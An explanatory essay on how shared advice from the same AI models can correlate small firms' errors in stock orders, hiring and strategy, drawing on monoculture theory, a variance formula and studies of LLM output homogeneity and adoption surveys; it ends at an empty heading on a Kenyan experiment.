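# Correlated business decisions when many firms take advice from the same AI model

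## What correlated decisions are and when they matter

Business decisions are correlated when they tend to succeed or err in the same direction at the same time. Firms have long had reasons to act alike, since they sell to the same customers, read the same trade press and watch one another. Small firms now have another reason, because many of their owners ask the same few language models about prices, stock, emergencies and hiring. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and can act on instructions.

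Suppose a thousand independent shops must decide in late summer how much to order for the holidays, and each owner gives last year's sales figures to the same AI model and asks for a number. The numbers will differ because the shops do. But if the model's estimates tend to be too high this year, most of the orders will probably be somewhat too large, and no owner can see this from one shop alone.

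Real shops already work in roughly this way. Shopify's *Meet the AI tool that's helping independent brands compete with retail giants* (2025) reports that more than 750,000 shops first used Sidekick, the AI assistant in Shopify's online-shop software, in the third quarter of 2025. That count is the company's own and includes shops that only wanted new product descriptions. In the same article, Jack Oswald, who runs the British accessories brand Cancha on his own, used Sidekick to plan production from the previous year's fourth-quarter sales. Shop Eat Surf Outdoor's *How Specialty Retailers Use AI to Boost Margins* (2026) describes Mark Moffett of Rooster Bus in Arizona, who asks Sidekick how fast particular items are selling while he places seasonal orders at trade shows. Both men had the tool work on their own sales records, which makes its answers differ more from shop to shop. But the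 shops share the tool's way of reading the records and whatever it assumes about the season ahead. Those assumptions can affect when shops buy as well as how much. In Morrow's *AI influence on holiday retail* (2026), Hitendra Chaturvedi, a professor of supply chain management, described AI tools that warned retailers about possible new tariffs or trouble in the Strait of Hormuz and suggested buying early.

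### Four reasons for acting alike

Suppose the thousand orders come in 8% above last year's. The similarity alone does not show that anything has gone wrong, because customers may have more money to spend, in which case the shops are right to order more. Or the model may have overestimated the season, and the shops share a common error, meaning a mistake that many firms make in the same direction because their advice has a common source. The owners may also have copied one another. Economists call this herding when a firm sets aside its own information to follow what others do. Herding requires that firms can see each other's choices, but shared advice does not, since a thousand owners can consult the same model without learning that the others did. The shops may also gain from matching, for instance because a wholesaler gives a better price on a line that the whole street stocks.

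Only the common error is a fault in the advice itself, and separating it from the effect of true facts takes care. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tried to separate the two using forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. He took 179 yes-or-no questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and later put them to three language models. The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20. But the crowd had also moved towards the truth, and the models' answers tended to lie in the same direction. Once Spiro allowed for this, he could not distinguish the models' separate influence from zero.

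That result gives shops little reassurance. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and Metaculus forecasters are experienced and made far more accurate predictions than the models did. According to Spiro, harm would require that the models have systematic biases, that these are similar enough across models that switching provider does not help, and that people absorb them. A shop owner with no forecasting record and twenty minutes to place an order seems more likely to absorb a bias than a regular Metaculus forecaster, though Spiro's data cannot show this.

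### Monoculture

Computer scientists use the word monoculture when many decision makers rely on the same or very similar models. The term comes from farming, where sowing one variety in every field may produce a high yield in ordinary years, but a single disease that the variety can't resist can destroy the whole crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) note that legal scholars had already drawn the parallel with credit scoring, where lenders' methods converged and then failed together when the economy turned. In their own model of two firms hiring from one pool, a shared ranking can lower the average quality of hires even without a shock, and even when it is more accurate than the firms' separate rankings.

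Raghavan has since become more sceptical. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against settling the question with a quick comparison to crops, and contrast monoculture with polyculture, in which different decision makers use different algorithms. The crop comparison suits stock orders better than hiring. A blight reduces the total harvest, and a thousand oversized orders add up to too much stock. But if a hundred people compete for ninety jobs, ten go without whatever software the employers use, and a monoculture changes which ten.

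A shop can be part of a monoculture without its owner knowing. Many vendors, the companies that supply models or tools built on them, do not train their own model. They use a foundation model, a general model (usually a language model) that many companies build their products on. Two neighbours who pay different vendors may therefore be getting advice from the same underlying model. Even different models have related faults, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that using several of them is "not a panacea".

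### How errors add up

The harm from a common error is easiest to see in the firms' average error. Let e₁, e₂, …, e_N be the errors of N firms, each measured as a percentage of the right order for that firm. Assume that each firm's errors average zero over many seasons and that all firms' errors have the same variance σ². The standard deviation σ is the typical size of an error. Assume also that the errors of any two firms have the same correlation ρ, which runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

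The average error is ē = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)/N. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances. Here there are N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different firms, each with covariance ρσ². Dividing by N² gives

Var(ē) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ].

The term (1 − ρ)/N comes from the mistakes peculiar to each firm. One shop orders too much and another too little, and these errors cancel more completely as the number of shops grows. The remaining term, ρ, represents the mistake that all the firms make together, so it does not depend on N. The product σ²ρ is the correlation floor, the part of the average error that does not shrink as firms are added. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to AI traders in a simulated financial market.

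Now put in the thousand shops and let each one's typical miss be 10%.

| Correlation ρ between any two shops | Standard deviation of the average error | Number of independent shops with the same average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.05% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 5.5% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 |

The last column is N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. At ρ = 0.3, the errors of a thousand shops cancel out about as well as those of 3.3 independent shops.

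Suppose each of 1,000 shops should order $50,000 of goods, for a total of $50 million. If their errors are independent, the total order is typically off by about $160,000. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, it is typically off by about $2.7 million. A shop couldn't tell the two cases apart from its own books, because its order is typically off by $5,000 in both.

Adding shops does little to reduce the average error when their errors are even slightly correlated. With a correlation of only 0.01, going from a thousand shops to a million lowers the average error from 1.05% to 1.00%, while a million independent shops would have an average error of 0.01%. With a thousand shops, the correlated part of the error outweighs the independent part once the correlation passes about 0.001, which is too slight for anyone to notice by comparing two shops.

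If each firm's error is the sum of a common part c, the same for all firms, and a private part that is independent across firms, then ρ is also the share of the error variance that comes from the common part, or the variance of c divided by σ². In the example with ρ = 0.3, the common part has a standard deviation of 5.5% and the private part 8.4%. Ross and colleagues split the common part into what users of one model family share and what everybody shares because they see the same news or face the same conditions. Spreading firms across several families removes the family part for pairs of firms that use different families, but not the part everybody shares.

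Two assumptions in the example need loosening before it resembles a real town. One is that all shops ask the model. If only a fifth of them do, and ρ is 0.3 among those and zero everywhere else, then only about 4% of all pairs are correlated and the average correlation is roughly 0.012. The average error is then 1.1%. That is much less than 5.5%, and still more than three times what independent shops would produce. (This treats an owner as either following the advice or ignoring it, when many will do something in between.)

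The other assumption is that errors average out to zero over the years. A model that recommended 5% too much every season would add 5% to the average order, on top of anything in the table. Owners and vendors have some chance of noticing such a steady bias. A shared error that changes sign from year to year is harder to catch, since each season's mistake looks like bad luck.

### Why small firms are the interesting case

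In *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, Gabaix (2011) showed that when a few firms are much larger than the rest, their individual ups and downs do not cancel out across the economy. He estimated that those of the hundred largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in output growth. A misjudged order at a national chain can therefore move the market even if no other firm makes the same mistake.

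No wholesaler notices whether a corner shop orders forty boxes or forty-four. The supply chain copes with thousands of such misjudgements because some shops order too much and others too little, so the errors largely cancel. When shops take advice from the same source, their errors can become more alike and cancel less, even if no firm grows and no firms coordinate. In the worked example, where the correlation between shops' errors is ρ = 0.3, the thousand shops together misjudge demand about as badly as a market of three or four chains would.

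However, this comparison overstates the harm from shared AI advice if it assumes that shops' errors were uncorrelated before AI. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people make correlated errors too, because they share a culture, biases and much of their information. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for the correlation between human forecasters' errors, and found a much higher correlation between language models' errors. Nobody has measured the correlation between errors in shopkeepers' stock orders. If it were 0.1, the average error before any shop used AI would already have been 3.2%, and the harm from shared advice would be the increase above that.

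### When shared advice is an improvement

If the advice is right, every firm that takes it improves at once. Moffett learned from Sidekick that the large sizes of a popular shirt were selling out, and his buyers changed their mix of sizes. If a thousand clothing shops all ordered too few large sizes, the same correction at every shop would give customers what they need. Small firms have the most to gain, since few can afford a forecaster.

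With many firms, the average error in the formula depends almost entirely on σ²ρ, so a model that halves each shop's typical error can quadruple the correlation without making the average error worse. Suppose owners on their own miss by 10% with a correlation of 0.1, and owners with a model miss by 5% with a correlation of 0.4. The average error is 3.2% in both cases, and every shop is better off with the model. If the second correlation were 0.6, the average error would rise to 3.9%. Each owner would still be right to use the model, but the wholesalers who fill the combined orders would be worse off than before. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, AI traders brought prices closer to true value when the information they shared was sound and drove prices away from it when that information was false.

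Hedden and Raghavan make a stronger case for a single source. In principle, one algorithm could combine all the information that many separate algorithms use, and it would then do at least as well as they do because it could always reproduce their results. They doubt that this is always practical, since someone has to collect and pay for all that information. They also think competition limits the damage, because a firm whose rivals all rely on one source can profit by finding information the source lacks. A large employer can act on that incentive, but I expect it would be weak for a shop with three employees that turned to the model because it had no time to look elsewhere.

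### Matching and differing

Even advice that is right for any one firm can be bad for all of them when they all follow it. Whether that happens depends on what firms gain by acting alike.

Firms sometimes benefit from making the same choice. Shops and wholesalers do better with one invoice format than with six, so a model that steers them all to the same one helps them even if another format is slightly better. In other decisions, firms do better when their choices differ. Suppose several hundred bakeries ask which mill to turn to if their usual supplier closes, and the model recommends the same excellent mill to all of them. If that mill can take on only fifty new customers, most of the bakeries have no backup, even though the model judged the mill correctly. The same problem arises when job applicants are scarce and many small employers get the same name at the top of their lists.

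*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) formalises the two situations as two-player games. In a coordination game, both players win if they choose the same option, and in a coordinated divergence game, both win if they choose different ones. Two bakeries that want different mills but pick at random among five equally good ones will choose the same mill one time in five. If both follow a model that always gives the same answer to the same question, they will choose the same mill every time, though in a coordination game this would make them win every time.

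The same researchers then tested 301 people and 16 language models on twelve open questions, such as naming any city in the world. Some had to give the same answer as an unseen partner of their own kind, and others had to give a different one. When the goal was to match, two copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time and two people 31%. When the goal was to differ, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people, even though the models' written reasoning often included the point that an obscure answer was needed. Naming a city is very different from choosing a mill. But the models in the experiment had the advantage of being told that a partner was choosing too, whereas an owner who asks for a backup supplier rarely mentions that hundreds of others are asking.

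Trying another firm also protects people seeking an offer far less when the firms' errors are correlated, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* argues.

For that reason, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) looks at the probability that every firm fails the same person, as well as how often each firm fails. The same arithmetic applies to a customer looking for a toy. If each of five shops has a 10% chance of running out, independently of the others, all five are out of stock once in 100,000 cases. If a single shared error determines whether they run out, all five are out of stock one time in ten.

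Markets can undo some of this correlation when firms make the same decision often. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which carriers' prices, capacities and ratings responded to the choices of AI shippers. On the first day, the shippers agreed on carriers about as strongly as the theory of monoculture predicts, but whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, not on which models were in use. A bakery looking for flour in an emergency chooses only once, so the market has no time to adjust.

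## How similar the answers of language models are

The correlation between firms' errors depends on how similar their advice is and how closely owners follow it. Researchers have mostly measured how similar the advice is. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) describes an early result by Doshi and Hauser (2024). Judges rated stories by writers who received ideas from an AI model as better written and more creative than those by unaided writers, but the AI-assisted stories were also more alike. Newer studies test whether models from different vendors agree with each other, and whether they still agree when they are wrong.

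### Why one model gives many people similar answers

A language model is a set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training and then uses to answer every customer. When two business owners type the same question, the model uses the same weights to calculate the same probabilities for the next word. Software picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Unless something else differs, such as an earlier conversation or an attached sales record, only these random choices can make the two replies different.

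A setting called temperature controls how random those draws are. If an option has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a baker asks the model for a backup mill, and at temperature 1 it names one of three mills with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The chance that a second baker who asks the same question is given the same mill is the sum of the squared probabilities.

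| Temperature | First mill | Second mill | Third mill | Chance that two bakers get the same name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% | 94% |

A vendor that lowers the temperature to make its product more predictable therefore turns a mild preference into near unanimity.

Training often makes a model's probabilities lopsided before temperature is applied. After a model has learned from a large amount of text, its developer usually puts it through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate example answers. In the preference training that follows, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. If 60% of raters prefer the first mill and 40% the second, the model wins the most comparisons by naming the first mill every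 time. Developers usually limit this by keeping the model close to its earlier state, but *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) cites research showing that common versions of preference training still steer models towards a single favoured reply.

Raising the temperature restores only some of the variety in a model's replies. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users to 25 leading models and collected 50 replies per question from each. They compared the replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Unrelated texts have a similarity near 0.1, and identical texts have a similarity of 1. At a temperature of 1, the average similarity among one model's replies to one question was above 0.8 for 79% of model-question pairs. At a temperature of 2, with a sampling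 method designed for variety, it was still above 0.8 for 61% of pairs. Rewording a question did not reliably add variety either, because different wordings sometimes produced identical passages.

### Why models from different vendors agree

Similarity scores are hard to interpret, so Parikh asked models for single words instead. He gave 105 models from more than twenty laboratories 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time. Asked for a car brand, they answered "Toyota" 94% of the time, and asked simply to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In the median category, the most common answer accounted for 58% of responses. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which lists of people's answers were available.

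Language models' second choices can also be similar. When a model named a condiment other than ketchup, it named mustard 91% of the time. A baker who rejects the first mill a model suggests, expecting other bakers to call it, may well get the same second suggestion as they do.

One explanation for the similarity is that vendors train their models on much the same books and web pages. Parikh tested a simple version of this, in which models just repeat the most common words. The answer that models gave most often was also the one most common in general use in only 14 of the 96 categories. If models had chosen answers in proportion to how common the words are, the top answer would have made up about 12% of the total on average, but it made up 63%. So overlapping training text probably supplies the possible answers, and something else narrows the choice among them.

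Much of the narrowing seems to come from supervised fine-tuning. Parikh studied three families of open models whose weights are published from each stage of training, and found that supervised fine-tuning moved their answers closer to those of other models than any other single stage did. Later preference training changed little. But the agreement may start earlier. *The One-Word Census* cites work on the same open models, including *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), which argues that fine-tuning brings out and strengthens agreement already present in the base model, the version trained only on raw text. If so, models that two vendors fine-tune separately could still give similar answers because their base models were already similar.

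Models are also trained on one another's output. Some developers train on replies from another company's model, a practice called distillation, which Patel and colleagues list among the hidden links between model families that their method cannot separate. Developers also do this less deliberately when they train on web data, which contains more and more text written by models. Xylogiannopoulos (2026), in *Experimental evidence of progressive ChatGPT models self-convergence*, reports that successive versions of ChatGPT produced increasingly similar texts and attributes this to model-written data on the internet. This is an inference, since vendors of closed models rarely disclose their training data. Jiang and colleagues also suspect that shared data or model-written text makes models' answers similar, but say the exact causes are unclear for the same reason.

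### Agreement on wrong answers

Two good advisers will often agree because both are right, so the most important evidence of common errors is how often models agree when both are wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

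On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is always choosing the same wrong answer, these results are about 0.40 and 0.34. The ρ in the formula for the average error is a different quantity, which concerns the size and direction of numerical errors. Part of the agreement comes from the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people taking the same test would probably favor them too.

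Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicts agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than two with different architectures, and two from the same company did so about 7 points more often than two from different companies. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2 points, so an owner who moved to another vendor's model of similar accuracy would have reduced the rate of shared mistakes from roughly 62% to 60%. Accuracy had a larger effect there. The more accurate the two models were, the more their remaining mistakes coincided, even between companies, so as models improve, σ falls but ρ may rise.

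Models from different vendors can have more in common than a buyer can find out. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

The third dataset is closer to a business decision. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairings by hand. A model's error was the difference between its rating and the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. That is more than twice the top of the range usually given for human forecasters, but the 0.65 is probably an overestimate, because any mistake in a human rating shifts every model's measured error by the same amount.

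### The résumé-screening simulation

Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate employers who screen the same applicants for the same kind of job. Each employer interviews the top quarter of its own ranking. They counted an applicant as systemically rejected if every employer the applicant applied to rejected them. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, each applicant would have a 0.75²⁰ chance, or about 0.3%, of getting no interviews. When each employer used a model picked at random from the 20 models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If all the employers use one model that gives each résumé a single score, they all interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%. Giving each employer a leading model from a different company led to slightly more systemic rejection than picking models at random, but both led to far less than using a single model.

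Some of that 20% may simply have been unsuitable for the job. The setting also lets one strong applicant collect twenty interviews, which a real employer with one vacancy would notice. In a second simulation, 30 employers with one opening each competed for 60 applicants. Here a shared model did not reduce the number of people hired, because an employer that lost its first choice moved down its list. The costs and benefits fell elsewhere:

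- Employers did worst when they all used one model, since the applicants whom human raters scored highest were then less likely to get a job. They did best with the newest models from several companies, whose higher accuracy more than made up for their correlated mistakes.
- Applicants who were hired were more likely to get an employer they wanted under a single model, because the same people received several offers and could choose.
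- Sending 30 applications instead of one made a job about seven times as likely when employers ranked at random, and only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Today's models are more accurate, and if the link between accuracy and shared mistakes has held, they agree with each other more often when they are wrong.

### Open-ended questions

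Most questions that business owners ask have no single correct answer. Jiang and colleagues compared different models' replies to their 100 open-ended questions and found that the average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. One question, which a shop owner might ask, requested a short description of a slim iPhone case with bold designs. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and shared other phrases later in their descriptions. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

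*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores lack a fair comparison. Two descriptions of the same phone case must share a subject, a length and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ. The researchers collected pairs of replies that answered the same question with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 mark. Jiang and colleagues' replies passed it two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after accounting for this baseline.

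Jiang and colleagues reported that when 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, the replies formed two visible groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues put nearly the same request to 15 newer models and labelled what each of the 750 replies compared time to. A river appeared in 80% of the replies and a weaver in 14%, with sculptors and pickpockets both more common than weavers. (Some replies offered more than one comparison.) Both teams found that one answer dominates, and much of their dispute is about how to describe the other answers.

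*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compared models' and people's responses to creative tasks. It found that the models' responses resembled one another far more than people's did, even after controlling for other explanations. Writing a shop's slogan or product description is a task of this kind.

### Whether the models are converging

If the answers are growing more alike, ρ may be rising even among owners who change nothing. Patel and colleagues collected replies from 69 model versions that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026, and analysed 68 of those versions. Each model listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects and answered the 100 questions that Jiang and colleagues had used. Patel and colleagues sorted the models into nine groups by release date and, within each group, measured the distance (one minus the similarity score)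 between replies from different providers' models.

On unusual uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 questions that real users had asked, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times, using different models to represent each provider, and the trend was downward every time. The decline is well supported for this measure, but its size depends heavily on the task.

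Whether models' answers are becoming more alike depends on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 features of their replies, including wording, sentence-by-sentence content, length and layout. Between 2024 and 2026, repeated replies from the same model grew closer together on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly, while replies from different models moved further apart on 14 of 21. The models did converge on the overall embedding score, as Patel and colleagues found, but not in detailed content and wording. Most of the 18 models came from five families, so the result may not hold for the assistants that most owners use.

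Parikh's results for one-word answers are also mixed. His score measures, in bits, how unlikely a model's answers are given the other models' answers, and a score one bit lower means the answers are twice as likely. OpenAI's models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for a version of GPT-6.1, and Google's, xAI's and Alibaba's models also moved towards the common answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, but the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Once Parikh allowed for the size class of the models, he found no trend across the whole panel. Models have therefore probably converged since 2023 in the general theme of their replies, but there is less evidence that their specific recommendations have converged. For firms that all use the same assistant, a more immediate concern is that each model's own replies are becoming more alike.

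### Strategic advice

Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina asked seven leading models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, to choose between two options in strategic business dilemmas, and ran about 15,000 simulations. University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* lists the seven dilemmas, which include whether to compete on a distinctive product or on low cost, whether to use technology to help workers or to replace them, and whether to plan for the long or the short term. The researchers also varied the kind of company, from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the form of the question.

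*Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return* (Levina) reports that models "almost uniformly" picked the same fashionable strategies, favouring distinctive products, helping workers and the long term. They differed noticeably on only one dilemma, whether to explore new business or make the most of existing strengths. ChatGPT tended towards exploring, and others towards existing strengths. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the shared preferences only modestly. *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds that the preferences often persisted when researchers reworded the prompt or asked the models to weigh pros and cons first.

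The finding about company detail matters most here, because differences in owners' circumstances are the main reason they should get different advice. A hardware shop that can't pay its suppliers in January needs cash within weeks, and a model that favours the long term would give it poor advice. If the model still favours the long term after the owner explains the problem, other shops short of cash will get the same poor advice.

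However, a forced choice exaggerates agreement. A model that rates two options almost equally must still pick one, and if it leans slightly toward one, it may pick that one every time. When the researchers let the models answer freely, the models often recommended both options. The choices are also very broad. Ten cafés that are all advised to be distinctive might become quite different from each other, or they might all add the same oat-milk menu, and the experiment can't show which. Managers who have read the same business books may also lean the same way without using a model.

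### The same data, analysed 158 times

The strength of *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) is its comparison with people. In an earlier project, 164 teams of finance researchers had each received the same 720 million trades in a European stock-index future and the same six questions about how the market had changed. Huang and colleagues gave that project's instructions and a description of the data to an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agent wrote the analysis code, ran it and corrected it until it produced results. Huang and colleagues ran the agent 158 times, starting from scratch each time.

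The answers are annual changes in percent. The table gives the median answer and the width of the range that holds the middle 80% of answers.

| Question: how did this change each year? | Median, AI | Median, people | Width of middle 80%, AI | Width of middle 80%, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Trading cost on market orders (realized spread) | −0.2 | 0.0 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
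| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Clients' realized spread | −0.8 | 0.1 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
| Share of client trades placed as market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

By this measure, the AI answers were closer together than the human teams' on five of the six questions. The middle half of the answers fell within a clearly narrower range for the AI on only three questions, so much of the difference arises because the AI produced fewer extreme results. On the question in the fifth row, the AI answers were much more spread out than the human teams'. When Huang and colleagues reduced each run to its choices on a standard list of methods, the middle half of the runs on that question gave the same result, which suggests that the spread came from details of the code outside the list.

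Huang and colleagues traced the similarity to the choice of method. The AI usually fitted a straight-line trend to the raw figures, while the human teams divided between that and two ways of averaging yearly changes. The AI almost never worked with daily data, and it rarely dropped the opening and closing periods of the trading day or removed extreme values, as a fair number of people did. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices. Huang and colleagues use "AI errors" to mean departures from human practice, some of which may be improvements.

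Unlike these teams, each shop supplies its own data, which helps, but a shared method can still produce a common error. Suppose a storm closed a whole town for a week last December. An owner who remembers it would leave that week's figures out of the forecast. An assistant that rarely removes unusual weeks would forecast too low for every shop in the town, even though each shop gave it different figures.

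### From similar text to similar decisions

If two replies were identical except that one recommended 400 boxes and the other 600, their embedding score would hardly reflect the difference. Other replies can recommend the same number and have little else in common. When Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate how similar pairs of replies were in meaning, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.42 with the embedding score, against 0.61 with a method that matched the replies sentence by sentence. A high embedding score is therefore weak evidence that two owners received the same recommendation, especially if the recommendation is a quantity.

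People also change what they take from a model before they publish or act on it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction, including papers written after language models became available to researchers in late 2022. Vocabulary grew more varied, with one standard measure up 19%, and sentence rhythm hardly changed. Shared four-word phrases became about a tenth more common from 2021 to 2025, but the rise began before these tools could have caused it. Researchers write for a living and face reviewers, so they probably edit more than a shop owner does. These results are therefore more a reason for caution about laboratory findings than a forecast for small firms.

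Matching decisions are not always harmful, and *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about model outputs in general. The tests of wrong answers, résumé ratings and repeated analyses of one dataset are closest to the harmful cases, since they record choices or numbers. None of them uses a small firm's own records. To measure ρ for stock orders, researchers could give a model the past sales of several hundred shops and ask how much each should buy for a season that has already ended. They could then compare the advice with what each shop could have sold.

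## How small firms use the advice

Similar advice leads to similar decisions only if owners ask for it, ask about similar things and then act on the replies. Surveys now give a fair picture of how many small firms use AI and what they use it for. What owners do with the replies is harder to observe. The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment with 640 business owners in Kenya.

### How many small firms use AI, and for what

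The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of American employers had used AI in a business function in the previous two weeks. The share was under 20% for firms with four or fewer employees and 37% for those with at least 250. About 14% of retailers used AI, compared with 34% of firms in finance and insurance. Use grew over those months among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones.

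Other surveys find much higher AI use than the Census Bureau does. In the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms*, 46% of 6,525 firms with 1 to 499 employees, surveyed in autumn 2025, said that the business or its employees used AI. That includes employees who draft emails with a chatbot, whom an owner answering the Census might leave out. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found a similar gap between about 18% of firms and about 41% of individuals who use generative AI for work. How the surveys find respondents also affects the results. The Federal Reserve Banks recruit firms through business and community organisations instead of drawing a random sample, while only about 10% of the firms that the Census Bureau contacts reply.

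Bank records, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to respond. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) examined payments by 4.6 million small firms with accounts at the bank and found that 12% paid for a generative AI service in 2025, up from under 4% in 2023. The bank could not count free accounts or AI features inside other software, so a shop that relies only on Shopify's Sidekick would not be counted.

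| Source | What it counts | Period | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Employers of all sizes, any business function, past two weeks | Dec 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% |
| Census Bureau | Retailers only | May 2026 | about 14% |
| Federal Reserve Banks | Firms with 1–499 employees, use by the business or its employees | Sept to Nov 2025 | 46% |
| JPMorganChase | Small firms that paid for generative AI | 2025 | 12% |

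Trends are hard to see in these surveys. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function, so the newer figures are not comparable with the older ones. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses* (Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of small firms in the Federal Reserve Banks' 2024 survey used AI or planned to. In the 2025 survey of employers the share was 61%, though the two surveys may not cover quite the same kinds of firm.

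Much of this use has little to do with the decisions that could move markets. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) surveyed firms that use AI and found that they used it most often in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). They were least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing, and sourcing is the function closest to stock orders. Employees used generative AI mostly for writing or editing. In the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, 83% of AI users used it for writing or marketing, and 51% for planning or analysis.

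Combining these shares gives a rough range of 8% to 23% for firms using AI for planning, analysis or strategy. The higher figure comes from the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, in which 46% of small employers used AI and 51% of those used it for planning or analysis. The lower figure comes from the Census data, in which 18% of firms used AI at the time and 45% of those used it for strategy. These uses do not necessarily include letting a model set prices or orders. Of the AI users in the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, about half were still experimenting and only 7% had fully integrated AI into the business. Accuracy was their most common difficulty, named by 46%, which suggests that many owners do not take the answers on trust.

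### Which vendors they use

There appear to be no published figures on how small firms divide their AI use among vendors. The closest substitute is data on consumer spending. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, analysed card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% of them paid for a service from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI in April 2026. OpenAI's customers made up 2.4% of all consumers and Anthropic's 0.5%, so more than four in five of those who paid were paying OpenAI. Small-business owners may well use personal subscriptions at work, but the data leave out free accounts and company contracts, either of which could be divided differently among vendors.

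In JPMorganChase's data, 72.5% of small firms that paid for AI in 2025 bought a single service, and 9% bought three or more. An owner who uses only one assistant can't easily tell when its forecast is unusual, though they could compare it with one from the free version of a rival product.

Egan and colleagues found that each major AI provider kept only 20% to 45% of its paying consumers for a year, and that switching rose around major model releases. Figures for vendor shares therefore go out of date quickly. Switching does not necessarily make the advice more varied, though, since a popular release may draw many owners to the same new model within weeks.

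### The Kenyan experiment

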